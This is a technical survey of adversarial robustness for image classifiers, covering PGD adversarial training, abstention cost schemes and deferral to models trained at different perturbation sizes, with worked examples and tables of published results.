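# Adversarial robustness through abstention and deferral to models trained at different perturbation sizes

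## The problem and the proposed remedy

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, and someone who knows how a network works can usually make it return a wrong label by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the changed picture is called an adversarial example. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep returning the right label when an attacker chooses the perturbation, up to a stated size.

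Researchers have a fairly dependable way of training networks for robustness, but a network trained to resist large perturbations usually gets more unaltered pictures wrong, and one trained against small perturbations fails on larger ones. One proposed remedy is to keep several networks, each trained for a different perturbation size, and to let the system pass a picture from one to another or decline to answer.

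### Perturbations and their size

The best-known example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They moved every colour value up or down by 0.007 on the scale used by GoogLeNet, an image network, in whichever direction raised the network's error. That is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the altered photograph looks the same as the original. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the pictures.

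Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the accumulation of many small changes. A network consists largely of weighted sums. If a sum has n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, an attacker who shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. This change grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε, and a photograph has many thousands of inputs.

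Researchers compare attacks by measuring the perturbation δ with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any number in the picture. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An 8-bit picture stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which programs usually divide by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker change every colour value by up to eight of the 255 steps. A value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Attack programs clip the result to the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes, so a value of 252 can rise only to 255.

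A perturbation limit ε means little without its norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) describes a public leaderboard that uses limits of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values. Shifting all of them by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, far over the ℓ2 limit, while an ℓ2 attacker who changes only one colour value can move it by 127 steps. The leaderboard's ℓ∞ limit for the larger photographs of ImageNet is 4/255. Croce and colleagues use limits small enough that the true label should stay the same. They call robustness to such perturbations necessary but not sufficient, since an attacker might also rotate a picture or shift its colours.

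All of these are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters an input after training. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes them from poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training data.

### Clean and robust accuracy

Let f be a classifier, and let x be a picture with true label y, drawn at random from the pictures the classifier will meet. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that f labels correctly:

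clean accuracy of f = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

Write attack ε for the largest perturbation the attacker may use. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that f labels correctly under every perturbation within that limit:

robust accuracy of f at ε = Pr[ f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

A picture counts as an error if any allowed perturbation makes the classifier get it wrong. The attacker may also leave the picture unaltered, so robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy. It can only fall or stay level as ε grows. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into the ordinary error on unaltered pictures and the boundary error, which is the share of pictures that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of the point where its answer changes.

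Measuring clean accuracy takes one pass over a test set, but measuring robust accuracy exactly would require checking whether any permitted perturbation of each picture causes an error, which Croce and colleagues note is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the pictures that the model still classifies correctly. This count gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have caused more errors. A certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within a stated distance changes the prediction, gives a lower bound, often well below the true value if the network was not trained for certification.

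### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the usual training method its standard form. Let θ stand for the network's parameters and L for its loss, a number that rises as the network's answer gets worse. Training looks for

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over pictures and labels. The inner maximum is the attack: find the permitted perturbation that hurts most. The outer minimum is the training: choose parameters that keep even this worst loss low. The ε in the formula is the training ε, the largest perturbation the network learns to withstand.

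Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an ℓ∞ limit, PGD runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point x′ within ε of the picture x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x′, which gives, for each colour value, the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction: x′ ← x′ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)).
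4. Project the result back into the permitted region, by returning any value that has strayed more than ε from its original to the edge of the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and keep the last point.

The training program then updates θ as in ordinary training, except that it replaces the original picture with the perturbed one and keeps the true label. For CIFAR-10, the settings were seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Seven such steps could change a pixel value by 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8. The method is slow because each update needs seven extra gradient computations.

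The support for this is mostly experimental. Danskin's theorem would guarantee that the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for training, but its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks. Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss fell steadily during training, and that 100,000 restarts of PGD on the same image ended at closely clustered loss values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

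Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under a seven-step PGD attack and to 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. A stronger attack could lower it further, so 45.8% is only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, its ordinary error was 12.7% and its boundary error was at least 41.5%.

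### Why one training ε forces a compromise

The training ε determines which features of an input a network can rely on. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, showed why with an artificial task. Each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that agrees with the label 95% of the time. It also has d weak features, each a noisy number with variance 1 whose mean is shifted towards the label by a small amount η. Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise, and with η = 3/√d the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time, which beats the strong feature. Now let an attacker shift every feature by ε against the label. The averaging classifier is still right 97.7% of the time at ε = η/3, but this falls to 84% at 2η/3 and to chance at η, and at 2η it is almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at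 95% throughout, because the attacker would need an ε of 1 to erase that feature. The average is the better choice only up to about ε = 0.45η, so the choice of training ε also determines which attacks the classifier will be second best against. Something similar seems to happen with photographs. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained networks at five values of ε, and the best score at each attack ε nearly always went to the network with the matching training ε.

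Researchers disagree about whether the compromise is unavoidable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that different classes in real image collections lie well apart, and proved that a classifier whose output changes slowly enough around each picture could then be both accurate and robust. They blame training methods that fail to impose this smoothness or that generalise poorly. The two results are compatible because Tsipras and colleagues used an invented task, and Yang and colleagues proved that a good classifier exists without giving a sure way to train it. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, still describe the compromise as an obstacle in practice. They report the common explanation that a boundary that must avoid a whole region around each training picture becomes more complicated and generalises worse.

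### Abstaining and deferring

A system that is unsure about an input can abstain, returning no class, or defer, passing the input to another model, which answers. Many papers say "reject" for "abstain". *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that abstains on a perturbed speed-limit sign and may then need a person to step in. A car that deferred would get a reading of the sign, though possibly a wrong one.

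Anqi Mao's doctoral thesis, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), dated January 2025 and posted that December, treats abstention and deferral in one framework. The framework has a predictor and several "experts", each of them another model or a person. A deferral function reads the input and returns either 0, in which case the predictor answers, or the number of the expert who should answer. When the predictor answers, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label. When expert j answers, the loss is typically that expert's error plus a base cost, such as the cost of running a larger model. Abstention is the special case with a single expert and a constant cost c.

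Suppose the predictor has a 40% chance of being wrong about a picture, for an expected cost of 0.4. Abstaining has a cost of c = 0.3. Deferring to a model that errs on 20% of such pictures, with a base cost of 0.05, has an expected cost of 0.25, so it is the best choice. If the second model errs half the time, the expected cost of deferring rises to 0.55 and abstaining is better. An attacker can cause this second case. If the attacker forces an abstention, the owner's cost is only c, but a deferred picture keeps its perturbation, which the attacker may have designed to fool both models.

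### The proposal and what it leaves open

In one sentence of the thesis's conclusion, Mao suggests that a system could abstain from perturbed inputs, or that these could be "deferred to multiple models trained with different perturbation sizes", with gains in both robustness and generalisation. We call such a set of models, each trained at a different ε, a pool. Mao lists the idea as future work, and the thesis does not test it. Most of the thesis concerns loss functions for learning a deferral function, and the experts in its image experiments on deferral differ in size but not in training ε. In the paper that Mao cites beside the proposal, Chen and colleagues train a single classifier that can abstain, so their work covers abstention but not deferral to a pool.

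The hope is presumably that a model trained at a small ε would handle clean images, a model trained at a large ε would handle perturbed ones, and the system would abstain when neither could be trusted. But the system has no access to the attack's ε and must estimate it from an image the attacker has already altered.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on the artificial task has at most 19% robust accuracy once the attack ε reaches 2η. A pool that always returns a label is itself a classifier, whatever rule it uses inside, so deferral alone cannot avoid this limit. The limit does not cover a system that can abstain. A system that abstains whenever the strong feature and the average of the weak ones disagree declines about 5% of clean inputs. Under attack at 2η, it gives a wrong label on only about 5% of inputs, but the attacker can make it decline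 nearly all the rest. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful an abstention is compared with a wrong label. Real photographs may not follow the artificial task, so experiments are needed to find out whether abstention helps with them.

The builder of such a system therefore has to start by setting a penalty for abstention, since answering perturbed inputs gains a system little if it can abstain on them without penalty. The builder then chooses the values of training ε for the pool, trains the models, and writes the abstention rule, which specifies what quantity, computed from the picture and the models' outputs, makes the system decline. Deferral can take several forms. The simplest combines one accurate model with one robust one. A cascade puts the models in a fixed order, and each answers or passes the input on. A learned deferral rule assigns each input directly to a model.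 In every case the builder has to test the finished system with an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence, because an attacker who knows the abstention and deferral rules can target them as well as the models.

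## What an abstention costs and how much it can gain

The penalty for abstaining can determine whether a system looks excellent or useless. In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, a system can abstain when the two kinds of feature disagree. Under attack at 2η, this system's robust error is close to 100% if every abstention counts as an error, but only about 5% if abstaining on a perturbed input carries no penalty.

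### Three ways to score an abstention

Suppose a system f returns either a class or an abstention, written ⊥. The strictest scheme counts every abstention as an error, so the score is the ordinary robust error, R_ε(f), which is one minus the robust accuracy at ε. Abstaining can never improve this score, because a guess would do at least as well.

A more lenient scheme makes it free to abstain on any perturbed input. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines the robust error with detection as

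D_ε(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y, or f(x + δ) is a wrong class for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Abstaining on a clean input counts as an error, so a system cannot get a perfect score by abstaining on everything. But there is no penalty for abstaining on a perturbed input, however small the perturbation.

Chen and colleagues showed how misleading this can be by testing confidence-calibrated adversarial training, a 2020 method that trains a network to assign low confidence to perturbed inputs and abstains when confidence is low. On the MNIST handwritten digits, it abstained on only 1.82% of clean test images, and its robust accuracy with detection was 75.5% at an ℓ∞ attack ε of 0.4, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, a perturbation of at most 0.02 was enough to make it abstain. That is about five of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, and a good classifier should have no trouble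 with a change that small.

Their remedy is a third scheme, in which the cost of an abstention depends on the size r of the perturbation. The cost ℓ(r) lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as r grows. The reasoning is that a slightly perturbed picture is usually still easy to classify, so the system ought to answer, while a heavily perturbed one may be beyond any classifier. They use two families of cost:

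step cost: ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise

ramp cost: ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)^t

The number α₀, between 0 and 1, sets the share of the attack ε within which an abstention is as bad as a wrong label. The exponent t sets how quickly the ramp falls. The total robust loss is the average, over pictures, of the worst cost the attacker can cause:

L_ε(f; ℓ) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of cost(x, δ) ]

Here cost(x, δ) is 1 if f(x + δ) is a wrong class, ℓ(‖δ‖) if f abstains, and 0 if f gives the right class. The other two schemes are special cases. A step cost with α₀ = 1 gives the ordinary robust error, and one with α₀ = 0 gives the robust error with detection.

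Only an evaluator who has the original picture can apply such a penalty. The running system receives only the perturbed picture and is not given r, so it cannot look up the penalty for abstaining before it decides. Chen and colleagues also assume that the penalty is unknown during training, and look for systems that do well under a range of penalties.

### From the robustness curve to a single loss

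To avoid a separate evaluation for every possible cost, Chen and colleagues measure a curve. For each α between 0 and 1, let

s(α) = Pr[ f(x + δ) ≠ y for some ‖δ‖ ≤ αε, or f(x + δ) is a wrong class for some ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

A wrong class counts as an error for any perturbation up to size ε, but an abstention counts only up to size αε. The robust error as a function of α is the curve s(α), and 1 − s(α) is the robustness curve. s(0) is the robust error with detection, and s(1) is the ordinary robust error. If a model never abstains, its curve is flat.

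Their Lemma 1 turns the curve into the total robust loss for any cost that falls from 1 at r = 0 to 0 at r = ε and is differentiable almost everywhere:

L_ε(f; ℓ) = −∫₀¹ s(α) dℓ(αε)

To see why, consider the worst the attacker can do with one picture. If some permitted perturbation produces a wrong class, or if the system abstains on the clean picture, the cost is 1. The share of such pictures is s(0). For any other picture, the attacker's best choice is the smallest perturbation that forces an abstention, because ℓ falls with distance. As α increases, s(α) rises by the share of pictures whose nearest abstention lies at that distance. Adding up these shares, each multiplied by its cost, and integrating by parts gives the lemma. For the two families of cost it becomes

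step cost: L = s(α₀)

ramp cost: L = t ∫₀¹ s(α)(1 − α)^(t−1) dα

Suppose a system's curve is 0.4 up to α = 0.5 and 0.6 above it, and a model that never abstains has a robust error of 0.5. Under a ramp with t = 2, the part of the curve below α = 0.5 has a weight of 0.75 and the rest 0.25. The system's loss is then 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45, which is lower than the model's 0.5. Under a step cost with α₀ = 0.75, the system's loss is s(0.75) = 0.60, which is higher than the model's.

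| Cost of an abstention | System that abstains | Model that never abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Step, α₀ = 0 (free on perturbed inputs) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Ramp, t = 4 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Ramp, t = 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Ramp, t = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Step, α₀ = 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The attacker can do full damage on 40% of the pictures. On another 20%, the attacker can force an abstention with a perturbation just over half the permitted size. If each such abstention has a loss of c, the total loss is 0.4 + 0.2c, which is below 0.5 only when c is below 0.5.

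The losses of measured systems can change just as sharply with the cost of abstaining. On MNIST at an attack ε of 0.4, confidence-calibrated training had a total robust loss of 0.245 when abstaining on perturbed digits was free. An ordinary adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold had a loss of 1.000, so the attacker could defeat it on every digit. With a step cost of α₀ = 0.05, the confidence-calibrated system's loss rose to 0.994, and its advantage almost disappeared. The choice of cost function can even reverse the ranking of methods. Chen and colleagues' method, which abstains when nearby inputs get different labels, beat confidence thresholds on MNIST at the training ε under step costs but lost to them under a ramp cost with t = 2.

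The comparison also has to include the best model that never abstains. In the artificial task, an attack of size ε = 2η can force the two-feature system to abstain with a shift of about η, half its size. With a ramp of t = 2, the penalty for each such abstention is roughly a quarter, and the total loss is about 0.3. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a loss of 0.05 whatever the penalty for abstaining, and its clean accuracy is nearly the same as the two-feature system's.

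### Abstaining near the boundary

Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives conditions under which abstention can help. It starts from any two-class classifier g that always answers. From g it builds a system that abstains on every input within a distance bε of g's decision boundary, the surface where g's answer changes, and otherwise returns g's answer. The width b of this buffer lies between 0 and 1. The theorem bounds the new system's curve by the robust error of g at another perturbation size:

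s(α) ≤ R_ε′(g), where ε′ = max{ (α + b)ε, (1 − b)ε }

The proof takes each kind of error in s(α) and shows that g would also err on that picture at ε′.

- Suppose the system abstains at some point within αε of the picture. That point lies within bε of the boundary, so the picture itself lies within (α + b)ε of it.
- Suppose instead that the system gives a wrong class at some point z within ε of the picture. Because the system answered, z lies outside the buffer, and g gives the same wrong class to everything within bε of z. Now move from z a fraction b of the way back to the picture. This step is at most bε long, so g is still wrong at the new point, which is at most (1 − b)ε from the picture.

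The buffer therefore makes a wrong class harder to force but an abstention easier. To get a wrong class, the attacker has to push a picture all the way through the buffer, which protects pictures that were only just too close to the boundary. An abstention takes a smaller push because the buffer begins before the boundary does. As long as α is below 1 − b, ε′ is below ε and the system does at least as well as g. If α is above 1 − b, the system may do worse than g.

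In the paper's example, g makes no errors on clean data and every picture lies at least 3ε/4 from the boundary. With b = 1/4, the system classifies every perturbation up to ε/2 correctly, and beyond that it either classifies correctly or abstains. So s(α) = 0 for every α up to 1/2, and the total robust loss is zero under any step cost with α₀ ≤ 1/2. The loss of g alone is the share of pictures between 3ε/4 and ε from the boundary, which might be large.

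How much a buffer gains depends on how far the pictures lie from the boundary. Theorem 3 gives the loss on each picture when g has no clean errors and b is at most 1/2. The loss on a picture at distance r from the boundary is 1 if r ≤ (1 − b)ε, ℓ(r − bε) if r is between (1 − b)ε and (1 + b)ε, and 0 beyond that. Suppose 30% of pictures lie 0.9ε from the boundary, another 30% lie 1.1ε from it, and the rest are much farther away. Without a buffer, the attacker can fool g only on the first group, for a loss of 0.30. With b = 1/4, the attacker can no longer get a wrong class from either group, but can force abstentions with perturbations of size 0.65ε in the first and 0.85ε in the second. A ramp with t = 2 makes the total loss only 0.04. A step cost with α₀ = 0.75 leaves it at 0.30, the same as for g alone. With α₀ = 0.9 it doubles to 0.60, because abstentions on the second group, which g alone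 would have classified correctly, now also count as full losses.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight. For any α, they place a few inputs on a line so that two with different labels lie only αε/2 apart. No system can label both correctly throughout a radius of αε around each, so every system must fail on at least one of them, and the resulting error equals the bound. No better bound can therefore hold for all data. The proof does not show whether photographs come close to this worst case, which requires inputs with different labels to be very close together.

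In practice, nobody can compute the exact distance from a picture to a deep network's decision boundary. A working system has to estimate it, for instance by using an attack to search for a nearby picture that the network labels differently.

### A limit on the gain from free abstention

With α = 0 and b = 1/2, Theorem 1 states that a classifier with a given robust error at ε/2 can be turned into a system whose robust error with detection at ε is no higher. Tramèr had already proved this case for any number of classes, along with a converse that limits what abstention can achieve. Given a system f whose robust error with detection at ε is β, Tramèr builds a classifier that always answers and whose ordinary robust error at ε/2 is at most β. The classifier handles a possibly perturbed input as follows.

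1. Run f. If it returns a class, return that class.
2. If f abstains, search all inputs within ε/2 for one on which f does not abstain, and return the class f gives there.
3. If no such input exists, return a random class.

Suppose an attacker moves a picture x by at most ε/2 and the classifier then returns a wrong class. If the wrong class came from step 1, f was wrong within ε/2 of x. If it came from step 2, f was wrong at a point within ε/2 of the perturbed picture, which by the triangle inequality is within ε of x. If it came from step 3, f abstains on everything within ε/2 of the perturbed picture, including the clean picture x, and abstaining on a clean picture is an error. In every case, x already counted as an error for f at perturbation size ε. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

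The search in step 2 is intractable for a neural network, so the classifier is impractical. But it uses f as trained, with no extra data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits today's robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does, and that nobody knows how to use unlimited computation at inference time to gain robustness. On this view, a surprisingly good system with abstention is as hard to believe as an equally good classifier at half the perturbation size. This argument gives reason to suspect such a result but does not disprove it.

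It also gives a rough estimate of the gain. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr used for comparison had an estimated robust accuracy of 79% at an ℓ∞ attack ε of 4/255 and 85% at 2/255. Allowing abstention without penalty could therefore raise its score at 4/255 from 79% to 85%. A larger gain would imply a classifier that beats 85% at 2/255. The system that gains these six points also abstains on clean pictures close to the decision boundary, and it is only sure to classify 85% of clean pictures correctly.

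Many published systems had claimed far more. Tramèr examined 14 detectors, which are classifiers that abstain when they judge an input to be adversarial, and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best known at the time. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the claimed robust accuracy with detection was 75% at an ℓ2 attack ε of 2.9. This would imply a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks that did not take the detector into account. One detector that had passed a test with an adaptive attack still implied a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 size of 2, where the best known had 10%, probably because the attack was too weak.

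Certified robust accuracy does not depend on the strength of the attack used in testing, and the certified results fit the reduction closely. The best certified classifier Tramèr considered had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. At twice these sizes, the figures were 33% and 32%. Tramèr notes that the comparison means less for certified systems, because extra computation can clearly help with certification.

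The reduction treats the system as a single function from pictures to classes or ⊥, so it applies to a pool with any deferral rule and any abstention rule. If a pool has surprisingly high robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, the builder can compare it with the robust accuracy of the best single classifier at 4/255. The limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved for their artificial task also applies to systems that abstain, but at twice the perturbation size. On that task, a system that returns the right class on at least 99% of clean inputs has a robust accuracy with detection of at most 19% once the attack ε reaches 4η. The corollary in Tramèr's paper has the size halved instead of doubled, which does not follow from the theorem.

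### When abstention provably helps

Two theoretical papers appear to disagree about the value of abstaining. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that a classifier with an abstain option can become more robust only by doing worse on clean inputs. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) proves that abstention can defeat an attacker who beats every classifier that always answers.

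Al Makdah and colleagues consider two classes with known probability distributions and a classifier with a fixed decision boundary. The designer can change only the region of inputs on which the classifier abstains. Their nominal error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier misclassifies or abstains on. Their adversarial error is the share of perturbed inputs that it misclassifies, not counting abstentions as errors. They prove that enlarging the abstention region always raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error.

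Suppose the inputs of the two classes are normally distributed around −1 and +1 with variance 1, and the attacker shifts every input by 0.5 towards the other class. With the boundary at 0, the nominal error is 15.9% and the adversarial error is 30.9%. If the classifier abstains between −0.5 and 0.5, the nominal error rises to 30.9% and the adversarial error falls to 15.9%. The additional nominal errors are all abstentions on inputs that the classifier would have got right.

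The result follows almost directly from the definitions. A larger region can only add abstentions, which never reduce nominal error and never increase adversarial error. Al Makdah and colleagues point out that a classifier with a different boundary and no abstention might reach the same nominal and adversarial errors, so their theorem does not settle whether abstaining is better than retraining. They also give a condition for choosing the region when inputs are single numbers. At the best region for a given nominal error, widening any edge slightly must reduce adversarial error by the same amount per unit of added nominal error. Otherwise, the designer could lower adversarial error at the same nominal error by widening one edge and narrowing another.

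Balcan and colleagues model a different attacker. A deep network turns each picture into a list of n numbers, its features, before choosing a class, and a tiny change to the picture can move the features a long way. In their model the attacker can move the features any distance, but only along a random line or within a random low-dimensional subspace. For any classifier that always answers, there is then at least one class where, for almost all inputs, the attacker can succeed along a random line with a probability of nearly one half. This holds however well the classes are separated, because the classifier has to assign a class to every point in feature space, and within a very large ball at least one class must occupy no more than half the volume. An attacker who starts from that class and moves far enough in a random direction has about an even chance of landing in another class.

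A system that can abstain does not have to label that empty territory. The one that Balcan and colleagues analyse finds the nearest training example in feature space, returns its class if it is within a distance τ, and abstains otherwise. To get a wrong class, the attacker's line must pass within τ of a training example from another class. If there are m training examples and the closest one from another class is at distance r, the chance of this is at most

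m (τ/r)^(n−1)

when τ is small compared with r. With 50,000 training examples, τ equal to a tenth of r and ten features, the bound is 0.005%. With only three features it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The system also has to answer on most clean inputs, and for this Balcan and colleagues assume that the inputs fall into a moderate number of tight clusters, with enough training examples to have at least one in each.

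The two results are compatible because Al Makdah and colleagues compare different abstention regions for one fixed classifier, while Balcan and colleagues compare a system that abstains with every classifier that does not. Al Makdah and colleagues' trade-off also appears in Balcan and colleagues' model, where raising τ never increases the number of clean inputs declined and never reduces the robust error. Balcan and colleagues choose τ to minimise the robust error plus c times the share of clean inputs declined. With c = 1/2, declining two more clean inputs per hundred is worth it if it prevents more than one error per hundred.

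Tramèr's reduction does not rule out this gain either. It applies only to a perturbation size that obeys the triangle inequality, and movement of any length within a random subspace sets no such size. The reduction does cover photographs under an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit, so Balcan and colleagues' guarantee does not carry over to them directly. The guarantee depends on the attacker having no control over the direction of movement. Balcan and colleagues note that no defence would work against an attacker who could move the features any distance in any direction.

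Neither paper penalizes abstaining on a perturbed input, either, and Balcan and colleagues' result depends heavily on this. An attacker who can move the features any distance can always move them more than τ from every training example, forcing the system to abstain on any input. If abstentions counted as errors, the system's robust error would be 100%.

### Abstaining with no fallback

A robot that abstains halfway through a task usually fails it, unless a person or another system takes over. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, measured this effect in simulation. They studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and a written instruction into a robot's movements. DeepThinkVLA, one of these models, writes out a plan before it acts. It completed 93.0% of its tasks on clean pictures and 49.8% under a ten-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ limit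 of 8/255.

They then added a monitor with two parts. One checks whether the written plan matches the instruction, and the other checks whether the movement is unusual compared with clean runs. They set the threshold to flag about 8% of clean runs and counted any flagged run as a failure. The monitor could not have raised the success rate, because they applied this rule afterwards to recorded runs and nothing could take over from the robot. The experiment therefore measures only how much the monitor lowers the success rate.

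Under attack, the success rate fell to 48.8% with the plan check alone and to 42.2% with the two checks weighted equally. The equally weighted monitor flagged 27.7% of the attacked runs. Of those 27.7 points, about 7.7 were runs that would have succeeded, and the other 20 were failures that the monitor would have stopped. If a failed run costs 1, the monitor reduces the total cost under attack only when an abstention costs less than 20.0/27.7, or about 0.72. The last column of the table gives this break-even cost for each version.

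| Monitor | Attacked runs flagged | Successes lost | Failures stopped | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan check only | 4.2% | 1.0% | 3.2% | 0.76 |
| Both checks, equal weight | 27.7% | 7.7% | 20.0% | 0.72 |
| Movement check only | 19.8% | 7.7% | 12.1% | 0.61 |

Whether these monitors are worth using depends on how bad a failure is compared with stopping early. If the failure is dropping a tool in a simulation, the two might be about equally bad, and none of the monitors would be worth using. If the failure is a collision with a person, all of them might be. It also depends on how often attacks happen, because the equally weighted monitor lowered success on clean runs by about 8 points, and nearly all of those runs would have gone well without it. If stopping early is half as bad as failing (an abstention cost of 0.5), more than a third of all runs would have to be attacked for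 that monitor to be worth using.

Trinh and colleagues also show how an unfair comparison can hide these drawbacks. When they used a fixed threshold without adjusting it on clean runs, the plan check abstained on 40% to 67% of clean runs, and the combined monitor appeared to beat it by 24.6 points. The advantage disappeared when both monitors had the same false-alarm target. An attacker who knew about the movement check pushed success even lower.

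A fallback that took over the runs flagged by the equally weighted monitor would need to complete only about 28% of them to bring success under attack back to 49.8%, and any more would be a gain. A person could probably manage that. Another model would receive the same perturbed images, so its success would depend on which perturbations it had been trained to handle.

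## Training models at several perturbation sizes

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained copies of the same network at different values of ε and attacked each copy at a range of perturbation sizes. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for WideResNet-28-10, a wide 28-layer image network. The attack is 20-step PGD in the ℓ∞ norm. Values of ε are in units of 1/255, and the best figure in each row is in bold.

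| Attack ε | Training ε = 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.43% | 81.77% | **82.67%** | 81.58% | 79.19% | 76.23% | 71.20% |
| 4 | 0.00% | 62.12% | 70.87% | **72.80%** | 71.81% | 69.95% | 66.20% |
| 6 | 0.00% | 39.50% | 56.25% | 62.01% | 62.91% | **63.28%** | 60.54% |
| 8 | 0.00% | 22.08% | 41.20% | 49.83% | 53.72% | **55.81%** | 54.67% |
| 10 | 0.00% | 11.15% | 28.19% | 38.37% | 44.65% | 47.70% | **48.12%** |
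| 12 | 0.00% | 5.18% | 17.54% | 28.08% | 35.93% | 39.84% | **42.09%** |

In the first four rows, accuracy rises with training ε to a peak and then falls. Training at too small an ε lowers accuracy much more than training at too large a one. Under an attack of size 8, the network trained at 2 is 33.7 points less accurate than the best network, while under an attack of size 2, the network trained at 12 is only 11.5 points behind the best. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) shows a similar asymmetry. A network trained at 0.1 is moderately robust there, while one trained at 0.2 keeps much of its accuracy even under larger perturbations.

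Accuracy under attack usually peaks at a training ε larger than the attack ε. Sridhar and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a smaller network, at every whole-number ε from 0 to 12. The best training ε was 4 for an attack of size 2, 8 for size 4 and 10 for size 6. Hou and Liu found instead that the network trained at the attack ε nearly always did best. Accuracy near the peak often varies by only a point or two, so the training recipe could explain the disagreement.

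The clean accuracies in the same experiment are less reliable. They range from 88.4% at a training ε of 2 to 82.8% at 12, but the network with no adversarial training reaches only 85.5%, when this architecture normally reaches 96.0%. The 82.8% also looks too high, because that network's accuracy drops by 11.6 points between clean images and an attack of size 2, but by only 5 to 7 points for each further increase of 2.

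*SORA* (2026), a paper on reducing the compute needed for adversarial training, reports a steeper and more typical decline. The results below are for N-FGSM, one of the methods it compares on CIFAR-10, with each network attacked at the ε it was trained on.

| Training and attack ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.40% | 66.44% |
| 8/255 | 79.05% | 48.73% |
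| 12/255 | 69.36% | 37.54% |
| 16/255 | 61.20% | 29.23% |

### The best current models

The best robust networks do far better than these. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary networks. The leaderboard measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Its top CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255. Its top ImageNet model has a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12% at 4/255. The best ordinary networks reach clean accuracies of 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The system with the smallest clean-accuracy gap on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, 4.27 points, mixes the outputs of a robust and an ordinary network.

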